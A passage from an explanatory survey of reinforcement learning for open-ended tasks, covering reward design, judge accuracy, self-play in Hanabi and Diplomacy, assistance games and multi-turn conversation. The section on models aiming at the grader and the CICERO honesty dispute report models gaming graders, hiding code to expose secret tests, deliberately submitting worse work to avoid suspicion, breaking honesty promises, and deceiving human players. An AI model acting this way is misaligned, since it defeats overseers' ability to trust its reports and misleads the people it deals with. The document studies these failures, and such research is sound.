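The rude email also gets 0.75, because "wrong" doesn't match "off" either and the insult doesn't lower the score. The warm email, which matches only "figures" and "Thursday", gets 0.42. Jiang and colleagues reduce the synonym problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point. They have no separate check for tone, which they expect the keywords to capture indirectly.

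The researchers tested the method on base models from the Qwen2.5 family, using GRPO on 10,000 prompts. The table gives the average score on five open-ended benchmarks:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| RL, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| RL, BLEU score against the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| RL, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RL, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
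| Imitation of 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RL, keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The random reward did little, so these gains needed a reward that carried information about the answers. The rubric judge, which followed the design of *Rubrics as Rewards*, did about as well as a reward model trained on a large set of human preferences. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so a stronger one might have done better.

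The keyword method beat the reward model by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger one. It led by 3.6 to 5.6 points on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, and by 0.8 to 1.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers. Most of its lead therefore came from following explicit instructions, the part of open-ended writing that is easiest to check.

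RL with keywords also takes only 0.71% more computation than training with random rewards. But imitating ten times as many references came within 0.6 points of it on the smaller model. The better argument for RL here is that it did less damage on other tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smaller model fell from 66.8 to 60.4 after the longer imitation training and rose to 67.9 after RL with keywords.

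### Separating broken answers from poor ones

The web applications that Jin and colleagues trained a model to build can fail in very different ways. One may not run at all, while another runs well but has a button that does nothing. Their environment checks each application in stages. An answer in the wrong format or with faulty source code gets 0, and one that would crash when it runs gets 0.1. Any other application gets

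$$R=0.2+0.8(1-P),$$

where $P$ adds up penalties for the requirements it fails to meet, according to their importance and the severity of the failure.

For the email, a developer could give 0 to a reply that isn't an email, 0.1 to one that leaves out the deadline, and between 0.2 and 1 to the rest. If a judge noticed the "as usual" in the rude email and gave it a 0.5 penalty, that email would get 0.6.

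Jin's team also uses the judge's diagnosis to improve credit assignment. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When an application scores below its batch's average, their method triples the weight of the code the judge blames for a fault. In the rude email, most of the correction would fall on "as usual" rather than on the request for new figures, which was fine. When an application scores above average, the faulty code keeps its normal weight and the rest gets 1.2 times its normal weight.

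They applied the method to Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of such applications. On MiniAppBench, its pass rates were:

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| RL, reward of 1 only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| RL, staged reward | 33.00% |
| RL, staged reward and located faults | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing rubric was almost useless, because when every application in a batch fails at least one requirement, they all get the same score and GRPO has no difference to learn from. The staged reward scores an application with one dead button above one that doesn't start. Adding information about where the faults were then helped more than the staging had. But penalising the faulty code even in above-average applications lowered the pass rate to 37.00%.

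The gains didn't extend to tools, one of six kinds of application, where the pass rate fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. The judge also inferred each application's behavior from its code, so an inference error would directly affect the reward.

Another reason for caution about open-ended tasks in general is that a language model expanded each user's request before training, settling important choices the user had left open, and the policy saw the expanded version. This makes the judging fair, because the judge can't mark the policy down for breaking a hidden rule. But it also removes much of the ambiguity found in requests such as one for a friendlier email, which doesn't specify how firm the deadline should sound.

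### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a model for how it organises its reasoning, regardless of its answer. The proposal follows earlier findings that correct reasoning tends to have a "small-world" structure, a network in which neighbouring points are closely connected and any point is only a few steps from any other.

Their program splits the reasoning into steps and uses a separate model to turn each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups similar steps, so that all the calculations might form one group and all the checks another. Each group becomes a point in a network, and a line joins two points if a step from one group directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

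$$\frac{1}{2}C+\frac{1}{1+L},$$

where $C$ measures how often two neighbours of the same point are also joined to each other, and $L$ is the average number of lines on the shortest path between two points.

Suppose the model plans the email to Sam, drafts it and then checks its tone. The three points form a chain, with $C=0$ and $L=4/3$, so the reward is about 0.43. If the model returns to its plan after checking the tone, the chain becomes a triangle, and $C$, $L$ and the reward are all 1. The calculation doesn't depend on the email, so the rude version also gets the full reward if the reasoning behind it forms a triangle.

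The method nevertheless worked well in the published tests. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 open-ended prompts and evaluated it on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users. PPO with the structure reward raised the model's score from 29.91 to 40.26, and GRPO raised it to 39.01. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reached only 30.34. Rewarding the model for being certain of its answers lowered the score slightly, to 29.20.

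The improvement was largest on tasks that are relatively easy to check. With PPO, the score rose by 15.3 points for code and 11.4 for mathematics, but by 6.0 for creative writing and 4.8 for information and advice. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, rewarding only the structure gave an average of 72.16 on four benchmarks, compared with 71.66 for rewarding correct answers and 64.51 before training. Since a reward that doesn't depend on the answer can't teach the model which answers are right, it probably brought out abilities the model already had.

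Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward. They check for particular kinds of failure, but these checks can't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. The results on open-ended tasks depend on automated judges, and different judges give different scores.

### How well models judge

More comparisons can make up for a judge's random mistakes. If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and its errors are independent, training needs about ten times as many comparisons as with a judge that is right 77% of the time. Consistent mistakes are worse, because more comparisons only reinforce them.

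These percentages come from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers had marked as confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

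The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this is only narrowly better than guessing. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic work. The test is too small to rank the models, but even those that were strong at other work evidently didn't come close to matching the experts.

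The researchers' estimated accuracy was 77%, but this overstates the accuracy of ordinary expert judgment because of how the pairs were selected. Before the discussions and filtering, estimated agreement was 53%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

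The models' mistakes appear to be systematic. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. RL against such a judge would produce proposals that follow the question closely, whether or not they are worth pursuing.

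Judging research is an extreme case, since even experts often can't tell which project will succeed. Most lines in a rubric are closer to checking whether an email mentions Thursday, which a model can do much more easily. But the rubric for the email failed because it left out the harder question of how Sam would react.

### Models that aim at the grader

RL reinforces whatever scored well, so a policy can exploit a judge without representing it at all. A more capable model may also work out what the judge rewards and pursue that on purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its judge behave identically whenever the judge rewards what users want.

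The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. In one experiment, they proceeded as follows:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite. They then made a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, and never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
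3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models often recognised the question as a test. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

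They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one preferring honesty and the other completion of the task. The models broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
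|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it didn't, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 sets of coding tasks, versions from later in the run also sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied between sets.

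These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks also involved code, where RL is most intensive and graders are easiest to recognise. The study is strong evidence that RL can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about other models, such as Olmo 3, or about how a chatbot behaves when it writes an email.

Højmark and colleagues list cases of models acting directly on their graders. Versions of o3 searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of attempts at some tasks. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

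Most of these graders were programs or answer keys, which leave less room for interpretation than a rubric. A model that learns to look for what the grader rewards should find more to exploit in a judge that overlooks insults. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this has already affected a released product. His impression, which is not based on measurement, is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted.

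Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of a substantial risk that AI systems will take over. On the most alarming reading, reward-seeking is an early step toward this, because training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Højmark's results support the claim that training can have this effect. But a takeover would require much more, including models that pursue high scores outside training and that people can't stop, and the experiment didn't test either.

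### Whether better checks can keep up

Developers can reply that no single judge has to be perfect. A program can check the facts and the format, a language model can apply the rubric, and people can inspect a sample of the highest-scoring answers for tricks. Developers can then add a check for each new trick they find, and an answer has to pass every check to earn a high reward.

Jin's web applications are good evidence for this reply, since the same kind of rubric that added almost nothing by itself worked well after programs had been sorted by whether they ran. The improvement carried over to ArtifactsBench, which has different tasks and a different scoring method, and where the model's score rose from 71.71 to 76.19. If RL had taught the model only to exploit its own judge, we would expect little or no gain there. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics,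 describes a similar result in which verifiers for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better together than either did alone. It also describes rubrics that catch bad reasoning in mathematical solutions that a verifier would accept because their final answers are right.

Models can also help repair the faults that training introduces. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these failures. But the agents could make progress because public benchmarks already measured the failures, which gave them a score to improve. Developers have no such score for a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

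Layered checks are more useful for tasks with more layers to check. A web application can be checked for format, code and behaviour before anyone judges whether it is pleasant to use. An email has very few such layers. A program can confirm that it mentions the figures and Thursday, but nearly every email a modern chatbot writes would pass. The differences that matter to Sam all fall between 0.2 and 1, where the reward depends on the judge alone.

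## Whether self-play can prepare an agent to deal with people

Self-play lets an agent practise whenever computing power is available, because its partner is a copy of itself. This was enough to master Go, but in games that need cooperation, agents trained only this way do much worse with people. The most successful remedy has been to keep their behaviour close to recorded human behaviour.

### Why self-play is enough for Go

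Go is a two-player *zero-sum* game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Self-play in such games aims for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing theirs alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. Someone who plays this way breaks even on average against anyone, whether an expert or someone who always plays rock.

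To see why this holds for other zero-sum games, let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be our average payoff when we play $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\sigma$. If $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ is an equilibrium, then for every $\sigma$

$$u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \ge\ u(\pi^*,\sigma^*).$$

The opponent's best reply to $\pi^*$ is $\sigma^*$, so switching to another strategy can't raise the opponent's payoff. The opponent gains only what we lose, so the switch can't lower our payoff. In a balanced game the right-hand side is zero, so $\pi^*$ never loses on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind without human data, given enough computing power and memory.

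The argument breaks down when the players share interests, because a partner who does something unexpected can then leave both of them worse off.

### Ten levers and a stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking to each other. If they choose the same lever, the reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

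An agent that practises with a copy of itself settles, by chance during training, on the same one of the nine 1.0 levers as its copy. A stranger trained the same way will have chosen that lever about one time in nine, so the two earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is a better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

Other-Play changes the training so that an agent can find this lever. In each episode, it shuffles the labels of the equivalent levers separately for each partner, so they can't rely on a private agreement. Suppose that the agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pulls a favourite 1.0 lever. After shuffling, its expected reward is

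$$0.9\,p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{9},$$

which is 0.11 when $p=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when $p=1$.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) says Hu's proof that this is the best method is informal, and restates the problem more exactly as one in which the players share no labels. People usually share labels, though. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark, but an agent that has never encountered human culture can't work out which one. Most of language also depends on shared conventions. For example, nothing in the structure of the week makes "Thursday" the right name for the day before Friday.

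### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they have a limited number of hints to give each other. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and then paired agents that had never met:

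| Training | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One agent trained by plain self-play used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and another used the same hint to mean "play your second card". The first column shows no sign of this problem.

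Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. With the Other-Play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with other bots that differed from it only in their random starting point, so scoring well with other bots did not guarantee scoring well with people. Other-Play helped a lot, but a hand-written program had averaged about 15 points with human partners in an earlier study.

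### Negotiators whose English drifted

Agents that talk freely can invent a whole language, whereas agents playing Hanabi can only invent meanings for a few hints. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls through conversation. The full set was worth 10 points to each side, but neither could see how much the other valued each item. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised with RL to raise their scores.

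When the researchers let both agents learn during self-play, the agents' wording diverged from human language. The reward depended only on how they divided the items, so if both had come to read "book book book" as a demand for three books, it would have earned the same reward as a polite request for them.

Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one agent learn, with the imitation agent as its unchanging partner. After every four RL updates they also made one update on the human conversations. The messages stayed mostly fluent, but practising with an imitation of people prepared the agent poorly for real ones:

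| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score with people | Share of talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| RL with look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

With look-ahead, the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result. A failed negotiation counted as 0.

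RL raised the score against the imitation agent by 1.7 points but lowered the score with people by 0.4. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The imitation agent eventually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The trained agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could later concede them.

### Diplomacy without conversation

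The board game Diplomacy involves both conflict and cooperation. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, and players who never form alliances rarely do well. The game is zero-sum overall, but the guarantee for self-play in zero-sum games covers only two players. With seven, two players can both gain at the expense of a third.

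In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. "No-press" means that players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. In a two-player version with the same map and rules, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of the time, so DORA hadn't reached an exact equilibrium even in the two-player version.

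An average player scores 14.3% in the seven-player game. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, but one SearchBot among six DORAs scored just 1.1%. DORA was evidently playing well by conventions that SearchBot didn't share. Two separately trained versions of DORA also scored below average among copies of each other, at 7.5% and 3.2%. An attack and the order supporting it have to match exactly, so two groups can have different but workable habits about who attacks and who supports, and a player who brings one group's habit into the other will fail.

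This is also evidence about the size of the action space. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible actions in a turn. Self-play worked despite this when the agent only had to beat an opponent, but ran into problems when the agent needed allies.

### Charging the agent for unusual play

The remedy in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 study was a KL penalty towards human play. The researchers trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate people and assumed that each player $i$ maximises

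$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with human play as the reference: $\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$.

Suppose that people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that the rarer move is worth 5 percentage points more. A player chooses the better move 15% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and 94% of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. The player never chooses a move that people would never make, however valuable it looks.

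The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of $\lambda$ but uses a very low value for its own moves. It therefore predicts roughly human behaviour from others while playing better than most people.

The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The two versions scored 27% and 26%. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that it was better than the best people. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

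In a test against a mixture of programs, an agent that learned from human games and then trained through self-play without the KL penalty scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The agent trained without the penalty also made less human moves as training continued. This complicates Yao's emphasis on the prior, because ordinary self-play can gradually remove the part of the prior that makes an agent a good partner. The KL penalty mainly helped AlphaStar explore, but in Diplomacy it also keeps the agent's play compatible with people's.

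### CICERO: planning what to say

Meta's CICERO (2022) played the full game, in which players negotiate privately before each turn. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it chose its messages:

1. A network trained on human games predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner adjusts the predictions, assuming that each player balances their own advantage against ordinary human play, and picks a good move for CICERO.
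3. The planner passes an *intent* to the language model. The intent contains CICERO's planned move and a move for the recipient. From the moves that the recipient might plausibly make, the planner takes the one that helps CICERO most.
4. The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from the messages of human players, writes a message that fits the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken CICERO's position.

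CICERO repeated these steps whenever it sent or received a message. Experts judged that 93% of its unfiltered messages were consistent with its plan, compared with 83% when the language model didn't receive an intent.

This design also prevented the drift that Lewis and colleagues had seen. CICERO learned the value of different positions through self-play, with a KL penalty and no simulated conversation. Its language model was trained only on human data, so RL could not change its English.

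CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

These results don't show how much the conversation contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), copies of CICERO played 180 games against one another with different kinds of messages. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 extra supply centres. The most useful kind of message was worth only 0.2 more than random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

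They then ran 24 games with people, and CICERO won 20. They measured persuasion by asking the human players for their planned moves before the talks and checking whether those plans changed as another player suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9%. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO is good because it chooses the right moves, and that it hardly reacts to what others say. Its language model was tiny by the standards of 2026, so its weak persuasion is a poor guide to what current models can do.

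### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

CICERO's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game records and, in *AI Deception*, called CICERO an expert liar. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England believed this, it told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of mind, because CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise.

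The developers defend CICERO as honest because each message reflected its plan at that moment. But the plan could change after every message, and nothing made CICERO warn a player whom it had promised something else. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that CICERO could technically have revised its plan between each of those messages, but argues that we don't normally call someone honest if their intentions last only until the next message. The filters made the problem worse because they could block an honest message that revealed an attack.

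CICERO also made a false statement that was unrelated to its plans. After it broke down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It was probably imitating how human players chat, since its planner dealt only with moves.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often players broke their word. Their program flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases in a test sample were real and the program missed vaguer promises such as an alliance, but they suggest that CICERO was no less reliable than its opponents.

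But people thought CICERO lied more than other people did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were bad at spotting lies, so their labels are weak evidence about CICERO's honesty. Still, people are unlikely to cooperate with an agent they distrust, even if it keeps its promises.

Whether CICERO was deceptive depends largely on whether we judge it by its plans or its effects. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges it by what it led other players to believe, and by that standard it was clearly deceptive. The paper attributes the deception to a game in which players do worse if they reveal hostile plans. On this account, removing dishonest examples from the training data isn't enough if the agent still does better by misleading people.

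### Language models as their own partners

A modern language model starts self-play with far more knowledge of human language and conventions than DORA had, and a KL penalty can help preserve that knowledge. But the *SPIRAL* model that practised only negotiation did worse at it than an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The test opponent was another AI model, so even a better result would not have shown that the *SPIRAL* model could negotiate with people.

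A copy of the model also shares its habits. Suppose a model tends to put the deadline in the last line of an email, and practises by writing to a copy that plays the recipient, Sam. The copy reads every line and sends the requested figures by Thursday, as asked, so training reinforces the habit. The real Sam overlooks any deadline that isn't in the first line, but more practice with the same copy won't reveal the mistake.

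Developers could pair the model with models from other companies, much as Hu and colleagues paired separately trained Hanabi agents. A failure would be a useful warning, with less at stake than a failure with people, but success would be weaker evidence that the model can deal with people, since other models may also read every email to the end, unlike many people.

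## Learning to interpret what a person wants in conversation

The rules of Go state what counts as winning, but only the user can say what would count as a good email to Sam, and they may not have decided yet. What the agent says can also change what they want. If the chatbot points out that Sam might overlook a deadline mentioned in the last line, the user may decide that warmth matters less than they thought.

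### A game whose goal only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game of this kind, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward

$$R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what the person does. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning and the person gains by teaching, so nobody has to add a separate reward for either.

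In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.52, the person slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

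People also choose words for what a listener will infer from them. When a user asks for an email and adds "he's missed two deadlines already", they are probably explaining how firm the email should be, rather than asking for that sentence to be included.

The definition treats $\theta$ as fixed, so it fits a user who knows what they want better than one who is still deciding.

### Hiding the goal from a Minecraft builder

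Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A player builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Placing or removing a block earns +1 if it brings the house closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the house further from it.

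PPO easily learned to build houses when it knew the blueprint. When it acted as an assistant that didn't know the blueprint, the standard version built 0% of the house, and the best modified version built 7%. The game had over 20,000 possible actions in both cases, so the number of actions can't explain the difference. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and it learned to place almost none.

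The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the player's goal from acting on it. Its network predicts which block belongs in each location and what the player will do next, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to choose an action. Working with a simulated player, it built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the player had to place or remove from 200 to 158.

Realistic simulated players were hard to make. Those trained by RL finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The most realistic ones combined planning with imitation of recorded human play, much like the best Diplomacy agents.

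In a test with real people, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had only learned to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them. The result shows that RL can train an agent to infer a hidden goal, but every participant had an exact blueprint, and few people have an equally exact plan for an email.

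### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a chatbot thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants a warmer greeting and a 30% chance that they want a softer deadline. The right email is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a question costs 0.1 because it takes up the user's time. Guessing the likelier reading is worth 0.7 on average, while asking first is worth

$$1-0.1=0.9.$$

If the more likely reading has probability $p$ and asking a question reduces the reward by $c$, the chatbot should ask when $p < 1-c$. If $c$ is 0.1, it should ask only when it is less than 90% sure of that reading.

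This choice changes when each reply is rewarded separately. The draft still earns 0.7 on average, but the question earns 0 from a judge looking for an email. The email written after the user answers earns 1, but that reward goes to the later reply. Developers could tell the judge to reward questions, but a question would have to earn more than 0.7 to be the better choice here, and the chatbot could then collect that reward by asking unnecessary questions. Laidlaw's team argues that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards each reply separately.

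Asking isn't always best even when the reward covers the whole conversation, because a user can correct a wrong draft. If a correction costs 0.2 and always works, guessing first is worth

$$0.7+0.3\times 0.8=0.94,$$

slightly more than asking. A draft can also help a user who hasn't decided what they want. But this strategy depends on the model's ability to recover from a wrong guess.

### Getting lost after a wrong guess

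In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models recover badly from early mistakes. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will say three hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so the right answer is five hours.

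The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summaries. When an instruction was split across several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the wording wasn't the main cause. In a smaller experiment with two models, scores fell even when the instruction was split into just two messages.

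A model's best attempts were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models often answered too early, assumed missing details and then relied on their own mistaken answers. If a chatbot recovers from only half of its wrong guesses, guessing first in the email example is worth $0.7+0.3\times0.5\times0.8=0.82$, and asking is once again the better choice.

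A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so the lack of a score can't be the only reason conversation is difficult. The simulated users were easier to deal with than many real ones, because they always gave all the necessary information eventually and never changed their minds. But they also revealed their requirements in smaller pieces than most people do.

Newer models do somewhat better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that when Laban's team repeated the test, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

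In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks and found losses ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. They then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This turned 51% of failures into successes but 15% of successes into failures. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, so a model's earlier replies explain some of the loss but probably not most of it. Removing them lowered scores on coding tasks, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping.

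The loss also appears with questions from real people. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' medical questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question, though follow-up questions may be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. It warns that part of this drop may have come from its judge, which didn't see the evidence the model had gathered earlier.

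### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers can give a question credit for what it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate several ways the conversation might continue after each reply and use the average result as the reward:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{history},\,m_j,\,\text{future}\mid g)\big].$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's reply, $g$ is the user's goal, and a language model simulates the user. The score $R^*$ combines success at the goal with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. A question about Sam's deadline can now receive a high reward if the simulated user's answer leads to a better email.

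They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and tested it with simulated users on writing documents, code and mathematics:

| Model | Similarity to the intended document (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM, trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
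| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

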